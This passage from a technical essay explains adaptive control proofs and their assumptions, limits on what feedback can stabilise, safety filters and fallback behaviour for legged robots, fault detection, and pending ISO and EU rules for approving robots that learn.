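That matters if the motor is weak, as in the earlier one-variable example. If *u* can be at most 1 in either direction, no controller can reduce an error of 0.5 or more when θ = 2. The adaptive controller in the example commands a correction of only about 0.43 when the error passes 0.5. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that the motor delivers whatever the controller commands.

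Faster adaptation lowers the limit on the peak error, to 0.14 with γ = 400. But it also makes the controller react more strongly to noise and to parts of the robot that the model leaves out.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on four assumptions:

- **The form of the uncertainty is known.** The controller doesn't have θ, but its designer must know that θ multiplies *x*.
- **The input can cancel the unknown term.** The correction acts on the same equation as θ, and in a known direction. If someone connected the motor backwards, the same rules would make the error grow.
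- **The unknown quantity changes slowly or not at all.** A sudden change in θ can raise V at once, and the error may then peak again.
- **The model leaves nothing out.** There are no delays, flexible parts or lasting outside forces.

*Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, gives a similar list for a common family of adaptive controllers. The designer must know the delay, an upper limit on the complexity of the equations, and the sign of the input's effect.

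The last assumption causes trouble even in the one-variable system. Suppose a constant push keeps the error slightly above zero. The estimate grows at the rate γx², so it then rises forever. This is harmless in the model, where stronger feedback only makes the error smaller, but in a real machine the ever-stronger feedback eventually makes some part the model leaves out oscillate.

### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

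By about 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable from any starting state. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these guarantees could fail if the controller's model left out even a small part of the system's behavior. The simulated system had a slow part that responded over about a second and a fast part that settled within a few tenths of a second. The controller's model included only the slow part.

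The adaptive controller adjusted two gains, one multiplying the measured output and the other the command. For the slow part alone, the ideal output gain is 1. With the fast part included, a fixed controller becomes unstable when the output gain exceeds about 17, which leaves a wide margin. The adaptive controller started with an output gain of 0.65.

| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
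|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t) | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin(8t) | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin(16.1t) | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin(8t) | Output settles, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Output settles for a long time, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles a second, the system's response lags half a cycle behind the input. A correction meant to reduce the error therefore increases it, and the adaptation keeps strengthening the correction.

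The second mechanism works at any frequency. The update rule multiplies the error by the measured output, and a disturbance in the measurement appears in both, so the product includes the square of the disturbance. That square has a positive average, which makes the controller's parameters drift steadily in one direction. The output can look steady during this drift, but the system becomes unstable once the feedback is too strong for the fast part.

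A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time until instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time. An acceptance test could end long before the failure, even if the same disturbance is present throughout. An operator of such a controller should therefore monitor its adapted parameters as well as the robot's motion.

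In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. The 1985 version is milder and accepts the algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" can guarantee stability.

In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation. A constant command provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of values, lying along a line, fit the data equally well, so a small disturbance can push the parameters along that line until the system becomes unstable. A command that varies slowly and strongly enough can determine both parameters. Åström also suggested adding small test movements or switching adaptation off when the data contain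 too little information. Switching it off would suit a robot standing still on a vibrating platform.

### Repairs and what they assume

One repair is to limit the adapted parameter. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) use a rule that slows the parameter's outward movement as it approaches a chosen limit and stops it there. They prove that the error then stays bounded for any bounded command and any starting error. The result covers a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs and colleagues' example.

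To choose the limit, the designer must know a range for the unknown parameter. The limit must be high enough for the controller to control every system in that range, but low enough that a fixed controller at the limit would remain stable even with the neglected dynamics. In the example, where the ideal strength is 1 and instability begins at about 17, a limit of 5 would leave room on both sides. The right limit is unclear for a machine whose fast dynamics nobody has measured.

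The repaired proof therefore again depends on a design set, which consists of every parameter value in a stated range and every neglected effect in a stated class. A broken leg could fall outside both. The proof also guarantees only that the error stays within some limit, which may be too large for a robot that has to balance.

In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use the same kind of limit in work aimed at aircraft. Their result covers linear systems in which sensors measure every state variable, and it removes earlier restrictions on the starting state. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that the influence of past errors can die out exponentially, which lets the controller tolerate slow parameter changes and small unmodelled effects.

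More recent theory still requires the unmodelled part to be small. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of nonlinear systems as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold. A more accurate model does not always give a stronger guarantee. If the controller's model is a neural network, a larger network may fit the real system better, which reduces the unmodelled part, but it can also react more sharply to its inputs, which lowers the threshold.

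Limits on the motors or on the allowed states weaken the guarantees further. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the analysis then yields only non-global guarantees, as in the earlier example with a weak motor.

### Adaptive control on walking robots

*Adaptive Force-based Control for Legged Robots* (Sombolestan, Chen and Nguyen, 2020) added adaptation to a controller for the A1 quadruped. The original controller uses an assumed mass to calculate which forces at the feet would move the trunk as desired. The added program runs a simplified model of the robot alongside the real one and uses the differences between their motions to update an estimate of six errors, three in the trunk's linear acceleration and three in its rotational acceleration. The controller then corrects for the estimated errors.

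*Adaptive Force-Based Control of Dynamic Legged Locomotion over Uneven Terrain* (Sombolestan and Nguyen, 2023) uses a version of L1 adaptive control, which estimates quickly but filters rapid changes out of the correction. Sombolestan and Nguyen explain that classical adaptive control does not describe how the system performs while it is still adapting. L1 control offers guarantees for that period too.

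On the real 12-kilogram robot, the original controller failed within two seconds of walking with a 3-kilogram load. With adaptation, the robot walked in all directions carrying 6 kilograms. When the robot had to stand 30 centimetres high with a 6-kilogram load, it stood about 20 centimetres too low under the original controller and about 2 centimetres too low under the adaptive one. With an 11-kilogram load, the adaptive controller's height error was still below 5 centimetres.

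These are demonstrations without success rates, and the original controller was a weak baseline. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the A1's factory controller carried more than 5 kilograms without this kind of adaptation. The experiment shows that adaptation kept one particular controller from failing, but not that an adaptive controller carries more than a good fixed one.

Sombolestan and colleagues prove that the difference between the real robot and the model stays bounded, but not that it disappears. They treat the legs as nearly weightless, ignore an effect of fast rotation, and assume that the unknown errors and their rates of change have upper limits.

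The proof is also weak where the forces reach their limits. It first bounds the trunk's motion by assuming that the feet deliver every force the controller commands, then reuses this bound for the case where friction prevents them from doing so. On ice, the feet may be unable to supply the force needed to keep the robot upright, so the proof does not rule out a fall.

Sombolestan and Nguyen later combined the same kind of adaptation with model predictive control, which allowed the A1 to trot and bound with an unknown load. The robot carried 5 kilograms over rough ground. It also walked on two layers of foam, although the controller's model doesn't describe soft ground. With the version without adaptation, the robot collapsed on the foam.

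*Adaptive CLF-MPC With Application To Quadrupedal Robots* (2021) instead adds the stability conditions from adaptive control to the predictive controller's optimization. A real quadruped using this method pulled two heavy boxes. The method handles payloads and constant unknown forces on the trunk, but not yet extra loads on the legs. A buyer would therefore have to ask where on the robot an unknown load may act, as well as how heavy it may be.

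### A predictive controller with a regret bound

A single estimated force describes the present disturbance but not how it will change as the robot moves. Zhou and colleagues therefore learn a function that predicts the unknown force from the robot's speed, orientation and commands. The function is a weighted sum of 50 fixed, randomly chosen wave-like curves. In each control cycle, 200 times a second, the program compares the predicted force with the force it calculates from the robot's motion, adjusts the weights slightly, and plans the next movement with the updated function.

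Their theorem compares the total cost over *T* steps with that of a controller that has the true function from the start:

regret ≤ constant × T^(3/4) + constant × √(T × sum of squared noise)

Without noise, the bound on average regret per step falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so the robot has to run 16 times as long to halve it. If noise of a constant size remains, the second term grows in proportion to *T*, and the average regret need not approach zero.

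The bound has three main conditions:

- The controller is stable for the systems that the program estimates along the way.
- The cost and the learned function do not change infinitely sharply.
- A weighted sum of the chosen curves can represent the unknown force exactly.

The first condition assumes much of what an operator would want proved. The last condition fails if the disturbance depends on something that is not an input to the function, such as the movement of water in a tank.

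Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree Go2, which had to follow a path on flat ground while an unknown force pulled it down.

| Downward force, as the weight of a load | Average position error, no adaptation | With L1 adaptation | With the learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 cm | 2.8 cm | 2.9 cm |
| 8 kg | 11.9 cm | 4.6 cm | 4.3 cm |
| 12 kg | Failed | 6.2 cm | 5.7 cm |

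Most of the improvement came from adapting at all, and learning a function added a little more. On rough ground with a force pulling backwards and down, the advantage over L1 adaptation was larger, at 21 percent. Adaptation slightly increased the error when there was no disturbance.

Both adaptive methods could still fail under extreme conditions, such as large forces on rough ground or an 8-kilogram load on a floor with changing friction. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden changes of foothold and unexpected contacts.

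### When the form of the uncertainty is unknown

All these proofs rely on some knowledge of how the disturbance acts. Guo surveys what remains possible without it. The central theorem, which Xie and Guo published in 2000, concerns a system with one output:

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + noise

The function *f* is completely unknown, and the noise has an upper limit that is also unknown. The theorem measures the size of the uncertainty by the slope L of *f*, ignoring jumps of limited size. Roughly, for any two outputs *y* and *z*:

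|f(y) − f(z)| ≤ L × |y − z| + constant

If L is below 3/2 + √2 (about 2.91), a single feedback law keeps the output bounded for every such *f*. At or above that threshold, every feedback law fails for some *f* in the class.

With an unlimited motor, the earlier one-variable controller could handle any multiplier *a*, but only because its designer knew that the system multiplied the error by a constant. If *f* can have any shape, a measurement at one output gives information about *f* only near that output.

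### Where the number 2.91 comes from

The successful feedback law records each past output and the effect *f* had there. At each step, it predicts the effect of *f* from the past output nearest the current one, then applies the correction that should bring the next output to the middle of the range visited so far.

Suppose the outputs so far lie between 0 and y(t), and the newest is the largest. The nearest earlier output is y(t−1). The true value of *f* can differ from the remembered one by L times the distance between them. Leaving out noise and jumps, the worst next output is:

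y(t+1) = y(t)/2 + L × (y(t) − y(t−1))

Starting from outputs of 1 and 2, L = 2 gives 3, 3.5 and then 2.75, so the growth stops, while L = 3 gives 4, 8, 16 and so on without end.

If each output is *r* times the previous one, the equation becomes r² − (L + ½)r + L = 0. It has a solution with *r* above 1 only if (L + ½)² ≥ 4L, which means L ≥ 3/2 + √2. Below that boundary, the pull toward the middle eventually outweighs the error in the guess. The full proof also covers noise and gaps inside the visited range.

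The theorem covers every feedback law, not only the one in this calculation. Its proof resembles a game against an opponent who invents *f* one value at a time. After each correction, the opponent picks a value of *f* that fits all earlier observations and sends the output as far away as possible. Because the feedback law is fixed in advance, the opponent can work out the whole sequence beforehand, and the chosen values define one ordinary function.

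That function can be as simple as the straight line f(y) = 3y + 1, which produces endless growth under the nearest-neighbour law. A controller designed for straight lines would handle this case easily but would fail on some other function.

### Other limits on feedback

If *f* depends on the last two outputs, the range of slopes that no feedback law can handle starts at about 1.80, according to Guo's survey. For three outputs, the same formula gives about 1.41. The two-output case matters for robots because predicting a position usually requires a velocity, which two successive positions provide. The survey leaves open whether some feedback law always works below these values.

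**Connected systems.** *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) extends the theorem to networks in which each part has the same unknown *f* and affects its neighbours. The limit becomes 2.91 divided by the largest total weight of influences on any one part. If that total is 2, the limit is about 1.46, even for a central controller that observes the whole network.

Knowing the shape of *f* helps, but feedback still fails if *f* grows too steeply. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the only unknown is a number that multiplies a function growing like y^b. Feedback can stabilize the system if *b* is below 4, but not if it is 4 or more. The noise leaves a small error in even the best estimate of the unknown number, and the steep function magnifies that error at every step.

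**Random switching.** Suppose a system multiplies the error by A₁ in one condition and by A₂ in another, and switches between them with probability *p* at each step. The controller can infer which condition has just held, but not whether a switch is about to happen. According to Guo, feedback can keep the average squared error bounded only if:

(A₂ − A₁)² × p × (1 − p) < 1

With multipliers of 1 and 4, stabilization is possible if switches occur at most about once every eight steps, or so often that the controller can rely on one at almost every step. Between those rates, it is impossible. A controller can therefore have a perfect model of both conditions and still fail because it cannot predict the next change.

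**Slow sampling.** A digital controller takes a reading every *h* seconds and holds its command constant between readings. For a system dx/dt = f(x) + u, where the size of *f* grows at most L times as fast as *x*, no such controller works for every *f* if L × h is above 7.53, but one does exist if L × h is below about 1.39. Guo's survey leaves the range between these values open.

For comparison, the falling motion of the dog-sized robot in the inverted pendulum example grows at a rate of about 5.7 per second. At 50 cycles a second, L × h would be 0.11. It would reach 1.39 if the controller's readings were about a quarter of a second apart. The comparison is rough, because the theorem covers a single variable and the pendulum has two, position and velocity, but it suggests that an ordinary policy runs fast enough.

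### Two results from 2026

The original theorem covers a single output, but a robot has many variables that affect one another. In *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, Liu (2026) proves that an exact limit also exists for any number of variables, even when each has its own input. For two variables, the limit lies between 1.4 and 2.91. It never rises as variables are added, and it approaches 1. It is below 1.141 for 100 variables and below 1.02 for 1,000.

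With one variable, a new extreme output can lie only above or below all the earlier ones, but with 100 variables the state can move in many new directions, so past observations are less likely to be close enough to help. Liu also shows that, at or above the limit, every feedback law has some *f* that drives the state to infinity even without any outside disturbance.

The second result reduces the memory the controller needs. The original feedback law stores every past observation, so its search for the nearest one takes longer as observations accumulate and may eventually miss the deadline for the next command. Yao (2026), in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records*, proves that six stored observations and five other numbers are enough to stabilize the one-variable system for every slope below 2.91.

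Yao's controller deletes an observation when its two neighbours are within a set distance of each other, which is at least a third of the width of the visited range. It therefore keeps at most six observations. If seven remained, then in order across the range, the distances from the first to the third, the third to the fifth and the fifth to the seventh would each exceed a third of the range, which is impossible. In a simulated power converter, the controller kept between two and six observations, while an earlier method with a fine grid kept 171 to 190.

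These results suggest that the limit comes less from a shortage of memory or computing power than from missing information about future outputs. For one variable, a controller with a tiny memory achieves everything feedback can, so a larger memory cannot raise the limit.

### What the limits mean for a learning robot

Guo defines a feedback law as any rule that calculates the next command from the observations so far. This includes a neural network with a memory, an adaptive controller and a program that retrains its policy while the robot walks. A program that uses random numbers also counts once its random seed is fixed. The theorems' limits on feedback therefore apply to every learning method used on the systems they describe.

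Learning can help by using information that the theorems leave out. Training in simulation, for instance, favours some functions *f* over others, and a camera may reveal an oil patch before a foot lands on it. Each narrows the unknowns to a smaller design set, and the advantage lasts only while the real robot stays in or near that set.

The numbers themselves do not transfer directly to a walking robot, for several reasons:

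- The slope counts only the unknown part of the dynamics. Yao notes that a controller can cancel any part that is already known, and engineers know a great deal about a robot's mechanics.
- The slope also depends on the time between commands. The growing part of the dog-sized robot's drift takes about 0.19 seconds, or nine policy cycles, to increase by a factor of 2.91.
- The theorems allow corrections of any size and apply an input directly to every variable. Real motors have limits, and a robot's trunk has no motor of its own, so in these respects the robot's problem is harder.
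- The theorems concern the worst function in a very large class. Many of those functions may describe no possible robot, so exceeding a limit does not mean that a particular robot will fall.

The theorems also guarantee only that the output stays bounded, which is a weak standard for success. A robot lying on its side has a bounded tilt, and so does one that swings through 80 degrees before recovering. To rule out a fall, a proof must specify the largest tilt from which the robot can recover and show that the controller always keeps the tilt within that limit.

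## Safety filters, fallback behaviour and approval for use

A safety filter is a separate program that overrides any command that could put the robot in a state from which it cannot recover. A proof that relies on such a filter assumes nothing about the controller, so the controller can be a neural network with no guarantee of its own, or one that is still learning.

### Finding the states that can still be saved

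The one-number system with a weak motor can be used to calculate the largest error from which a robot can recover. Each step triples the error, and the motor can add a correction between −2 and 2. Suppose pushes can also change the error by up to 0.2 per step, and an error of 2 counts as a fall. From an error of 0.9, the full correction leaves 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, and the worst push brings the error back to 0.9. From 0.91, the worst push leaves 0.93, and further pushes of that size make the error grow until the robot falls. The recoverable errors are therefore those from −0.9 to 0.9.

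The filter permits a command only if the next error would stay in this range under any push up to 0.2. Suppose the error is 0.5 and the controller commands −0.5, which would leave an error of 1.0 even without a push. The permitted commands run from −2 to −0.8, so the filter substitutes −0.8, the nearest. At an error of 0.1, it permits everything from −1 to 0.4 and rarely intervenes. At 0.9, it permits only −2. Every error in the range has at least one permitted command, so the error never leaves the range as long as the model is right and no push exceeds 0.2.

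For a robot, engineers first define a margin l(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is zero or less when the robot has failed. They then calculate the value V(x), the smallest margin the robot will ever have from state *x* onward if it gets the best commands and the worst disturbances:

V(x) = min { l(x), max over commands of [ min over disturbances of V(next state) ] }

In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a program starts with V equal to l at every point on a grid of states, then updates V repeatedly until the values settle. The robot can still be kept safe from any state where V is positive.

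The grid makes this calculation impractical for a whole robot. According to *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), the calculation is practical for at most five or six state variables, but a walking robot needs 30 to 50. With ten values for each of 36 variables, the grid would have 10³⁶ points. Control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the robot may approach unsafe states, avoid the grid, but there is no general procedure for constructing them. Designers of quadruped filters have therefore either used a simplified model of the robot or approximated the worst case.

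### A three-number model that prevents collisions

Lin, Peng and Bansal, in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, describe the Unitree Go1 quadruped with three numbers, two for its position and one for its heading. In this model the robot moves at the commanded speed and turns at the commanded rate. Slipping, delays and the walking controller's inaccuracy all count as disturbances, up to a stated bound. The filter works as follows:

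1. Before deployment, a program generates 1,000 random layouts of round obstacles, each with its own disturbance bound, and calculates V on a grid of 600,000 points.
2. A neural network learns to predict V from a laser scan of the surroundings, the disturbance bound and the robot's state.
3. On the robot, the planner's commands pass unchanged while the predicted V is above 0.49 metres.
4. At or below 0.49 metres, the filter chooses the command closest to the planner's under which V would not fall, even with the worst disturbance. If no command meets this condition, the filter accepts a violation but penalizes it heavily.

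The 0.49-metre margin allows for errors in the network's estimate of V. Using ten million examples, Lin and colleagues calculated that the network overestimates V by more than this in at most 1 percent of cases like those in its validation data. Reducing that share to 0.1 percent would require a margin of 0.99 metres, which would leave the robot little room to move indoors.

The filter was tested on the real Go1 ten times with each of five controllers, in a maze of walls and round obstacles. The tests were then repeated with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle.

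| | Normal floor | Floor with oil |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 19 successes, 31 collisions | 2 successes, 48 collisions |
| With the filter | 47 successes, 1 collision | 40 successes, 9 collisions |

In the other three runs, the robot ran out of time. Two of the five controllers headed straight for the goal without any obstacle avoidance, so part of the improvement was easy to achieve. Still, the same filter worked with all five controllers without retraining. The nine collisions on oil also show that a working filter can fall short of its theorem's guarantee, which assumes that V is exact and the disturbance stays within its bound.

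The filter changes only the speed and turning commands. Its model doesn't include the robot's tilt or legs, so the filter relies on the existing walking controller to keep the robot upright.

### A simulated opponent that prevents falls

Nguyen and colleagues keep all 36 variables of a quadruped's motion but give up computing the exact worst case. In simulation, they train a safety policy together with an adversary that can push any point on the trunk, in any direction, with up to 50 newtons of force. The robot has fallen if any part other than a foot touches the ground.

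About 3.5 times a second, the filter runs a three-second simulation from the robot's current state. The simulated robot first carries out the walking controller's proposed command, then follows the safety policy while the adversary attacks. If it reaches a low, stable stance on four feet without falling, the walking controller stays in control of the real robot. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

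The simulated robot must reach the stance, not just stay up until the simulation ends, because a robot that is already toppling may not hit the ground for another half second. In tests with short simulations, a filter that checked only for falls led to more falls than the walking controller without a filter. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) deals with a related problem for a Unitree Go2 that jumps a 25-centimetre gap. Filters that required only a safe arrival often got the robot across but left it vulnerable during landing, so the paper's filter also requires the robot to remain safe afterwards.

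With a safety filter, a Spirit S40 quadruped completed seven of ten runs without falling while people tugged it with a rope. With only its hand-designed walking controller, it fell in all ten. The weakest tug in any failed run peaked at 52.7 newtons, just above the 50-newton maximum the filter was designed for. With the filter, the robot also crossed a slope and foam mounds in all ten trials, although training had included only flat ground. Without it, the robot succeeded in five of ten trials, but its successful crossings averaged 16 seconds instead of 41.

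A Go2 with the filter stayed up in eight of ten runs and withstood one tug of 215 newtons. The manufacturer's controller stayed up in seven of ten, so the filter made a weak walking controller roughly as robust as a good commercial one. *MAGICS* (2024), which changes how the safety policy and adversary train, reports that a Go2 withstood tugs peaking above 120 newtons throughout a 25-second test.

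None of these results establishes the worst case. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary against the finished filter, with the same 50-newton limit. With the filter on, the robot avoided a fall in only 3 percent of 1,000 simulated games against this adversary, compared with 84 percent under random pushes. The starting states were probably difficult, because the walking controller alone avoided a fall in only 3 percent of games under random pushes. But the new adversary still found attacks that the filter's built-in adversary had missed.

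As with any adversarial search, the filter's prediction of a fall is more reliable than its prediction of a recovery. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone where failure would be unacceptable.

### What happens when the bound or the model is wrong

Even an exact filter guarantees safety only for its design set. In the one-number system, if pushes reach 0.3 instead of 0.2 and the motor is already at its limit, three pushes take the error from 0.9 to 1.0, 1.3 and 2.2, and the robot falls. If a change in the robot instead raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.5, the error goes from 0.9 to 1.15 and 2.03 without any push. In both cases the filter allows the error to reach 0.9, which is no longer safe.

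A filter can make such a failure more likely if people trust it enough to let the controller behave more aggressively. After an unspecified change such as a broken leg, a slower controller that stays well inside the calculated safety limits may be safer than a fast one that relies on the filter.

Lin and colleagues update the disturbance bound while the robot moves. Their program compares the robot's position with the one the simple model predicts from the robot's state two seconds earlier. A gap of 0.6 metres gives an estimated disturbance of 0.3 metres per second. The program collects these estimates for two seconds, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the new bound at the average of the rest plus two standard deviations.

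The updates make a large difference. In simulation, a controller that headed straight for the goal succeeded in 20 percent of runs without a filter, 21 percent with the filter but no updates, and 91 percent with both. On a real oiled floor, Lin and colleagues' filter succeeded in eight of ten runs, while a competing filter without such updates succeeded in two of ten with the same controller.

But updating replaces one assumption with several others. The disturbance must stay roughly constant over each two-second interval, and the next few seconds must resemble the last few. If the robot steps onto oil, then half a second later it has spent only a quarter of the latest interval there, so the latest estimate is about a quarter of the true disturbance. The bound is lower still because it also draws on older estimates. At 1 metre per second, the robot has travelled half a metre by then. Lin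 and colleagues name this delay, and disturbances that exceed the estimated bound, as causes of the remaining collisions.

The form of the disturbance must also stay the same. If a damaged leg makes the robot drift sideways, the estimate rises and the filter keeps the robot further from obstacles. But if the damage makes the robot likely to fall, the three-number model has no variable to represent that risk.

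A large bound may also stop the robot from making progress if the filter classifies every route as unsafe. To keep the robot moving in narrow corridors, Lin and colleagues had to remove the 0.49-metre margin and ignore laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of it. These changes took away protection where the walls were closest.

### Detecting that conditions have left the design set

A detector can warn that the filter's assumptions no longer hold, usually by comparing predicted with measured motion. The warning is useful only if the filter keeps some margin for the push that triggers it. In the one-number system without sensor noise, the model predicts each error to within 0.2, so any larger discrepancy proves that the assumptions are wrong. At an error of 0.9, however, a push of 0.3 triggers the alarm but also takes the error out of the recoverable range. If the designers instead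 calculate the range for pushes of up to 0.4, it shrinks to 0.8, and the first unexpected push leaves the error within the limit for pushes of the expected size.

Another approach is to train several networks to make the same prediction and raise an alarm when they disagree, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

Sensors are noisy, so a detector needs a threshold. At 50 checks a second, a robot makes 180,000 checks an hour. If noise exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 checks, the robot raises almost two false alarms an hour. Requiring ten readings in a row above the threshold would remove most of them but delay the response by a fifth of a second.

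A detector that catches nearly every fault can still produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a robot has one fault per 1,000 hours, and its detector catches 99 percent of faults but gives one false alarm per 100 hours. Over 1,000 hours, the detector will give about ten false alarms and one true alarm. If every alarm stops an inspection, operators may start to ignore the alarms or raise the detection threshold.

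Engineers can measure a fault detector's false-alarm rate before deployment. For example, they can record the largest prediction error in each of 999 normal runs and set the alarm threshold at the highest value. A new normal run under the same conditions then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. Engineers cannot measure the missed-alarm rate for unspecified disturbances this way, because they would need a representative sample of faults that nobody has thought of. A supplier can report how many of 50 simulated faults a detector caught, but that figure covers only those 50 faults.

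Some faults don't show in the sensor readings before they cause a failure, such as a cracked leg that moves normally until it snaps. Others look like an anticipated disturbance. For example, a weak motor can look like a payload, so the detector raises no alarm even though the robot may need a different response.

### Why cutting the power is not a safe stop

An emergency stop on most machines removes power, because a saw or conveyor without power soon comes to rest. A legged robot needs its motors to stand, so it can fall when power is cut. If its legs gave way completely, a dog-sized robot with its centre of mass 0.3 metres up would reach the floor in about a quarter of a second. A humanoid could fall onto someone standing beside it. Locking the joints doesn't reliably prevent a fall either, because a robot in mid-stride may need another step to keep its balance.

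A legged robot therefore needs a fallback, an action that brings it to a state where it can safely stay. For the S40, Nguyen and colleagues chose a low stance with all four feet on the ground. The robot withstood sideways tugs of 140 to 174 newtons in that stance, compared with 59 to 97 newtons under the hand-designed walking controller. *SAC-Loco* (2025) uses a more active fallback on the Go2. The robot normally yields to a pull, but a separate recovery policy takes over when a pull threatens its balance.

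The filter must start switching to a fallback early enough that recovery is still possible after delays in sensing and switching. *Physical AI* adds that a filter needs recent estimates of the robot's state, justified limits on the errors in those estimates, and rules for returning control to the main controller without switching back and forth. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the states in which each of three filter designs that rely on a backup controller does not override the main controller.

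A fallback depends on many of the parts whose failure may make it necessary. The low stance needs working motors, a power supply and ground that can support four feet. It may be impossible on a staircase or with a missing leg, and a humanoid has only two feet. If the battery fails, no program can keep the robot up. In those cases, an operator has to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

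### The standard for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to the proposal for the standard, which MTA published, existing standards leave a gap because the one for driverless trucks excludes such robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

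ISO (2025) listed the text as a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026 it had become a committee draft, and the committee had begun consulting on it. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. Suppliers therefore cannot yet certify a robot to the finished standard, and the requirements may still change.

The draft applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It also does not cover hazards related to underground use, nuclear environments or potentially explosive atmospheres. Legged robots already inspect mines, nuclear plants and oil and gas facilities, so buyers in those industries will need other rules for some of their main hazards.

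The draft covers robots used as intended and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. These conditions resemble a design set. A certificate would therefore be most informative about anticipated disturbances, and a buyer would still have to ask what the robot does when something else happens.

### Approving a frozen controller

If the weights stay fixed, testers examine the same controller that is deployed. Approval can then be based on a stated design set, test results with the number of trials, and a filter and fallback that the testers have also examined. If the controller has memory, the tests need to cover sequences of conditions as well as single ones.

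Nguyen and colleagues argue for approval based on the worst case. They point out that regulators certify a lift for all loads up to 300 kilograms, not for 95 percent of them. Likewise, a robot approved for pushes of up to 50 newtons should withstand every such push. This would give operators and bystanders a clear promise, and a fall caused by a push within that limit would break it.

An engineer can test a lift at its maximum load and use well-understood mechanics to show that it can carry lighter ones. Testing a robot with the strongest push doesn't support the same inference, because pushes also vary in direction, location and timing, and the worst combination may not involve the strongest push. Nguyen and colleagues tested their filter against a specially trained adversary, but they do not have the proof needed to certify it for the worst case.

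The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will govern new machinery from 20 January 2027. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. According to the European Parliament's summary, the regulation requires an independent body to assess six categories of machinery. Two of them concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in.

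The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A safety filter fits this definition well, but it is less clear whether an ordinary walking policy does. The policy keeps the robot from falling on people, but its main purpose is to make the robot walk.

It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network trained before sale and then frozen. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation does not technically define the term and that most machine-learning systems in use are frozen in this way. On a narrow reading, frozen weights do not evolve, so the manufacturer may not need an independent assessment under these two categories. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* supports a broader reading, in which the wording covers AI-based machine-safety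 systems.

Lin and colleagues' filter uses a frozen network, but its disturbance bound changes while the robot moves. One manufacturer could describe it as a fixed program with a changing input, and another as a partly self-evolving safety system. A buyer should therefore ask whether an independent body assessed the filter, whatever label the manufacturer uses.

More detailed AI requirements are due later. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 exempted machinery from direct application of most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Union, the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on their content. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act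 to show that they comply.

### Approving a controller that changes after sale

If the controller keeps learning, the manufacturer could test every update before the robot uses it, but this is slow. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure, so a robot that adapts in ten minutes would spend far longer in testing than in learning. Testing in simulation is faster, but the simulator does not include unspecified changes.

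Another option is to freeze the filter and the fallback while the controller changes, so that approval would rest mainly on the frozen parts. Lin and colleagues' results with five controllers support this approach for collisions, although a newly learned gait that falls more easily would undermine their filter. A filter against falls, such as Nguyen and colleagues', could protect a changing gait more directly, but it simulates an undamaged robot. If the controller is learning because a leg has broken, the filter's model is also wrong, and the filter needs an update when the operator most wants to keep it fixed.

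Approval could also cover limits on learning, such as which weights may change, by how much and under what supervision. The robot would keep the last approved policy and return to it if an update failed. This works for wear or a new floor, but after damage the robot may no longer be able to walk with the approved policy.

The EU regulation already classes some changes after sale as "substantial modifications". These are physical or digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. They must also require new guards or protective devices, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An operator who retrains a walking policy for an oily deck without the manufacturer's involvement could be making a substantial modification if the new gait requires extra protection.

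If the manufacturer planned for the robot to learn, the same change may fall outside the definition, even if nobody foresaw the resulting gait. The manufacturer's documents would therefore need to state both that the robot would learn and which results of learning were planned for. An operator can keep a practical record of the policy version in use, the data that changed it, and the tests it passed before the robot returned to work near people.
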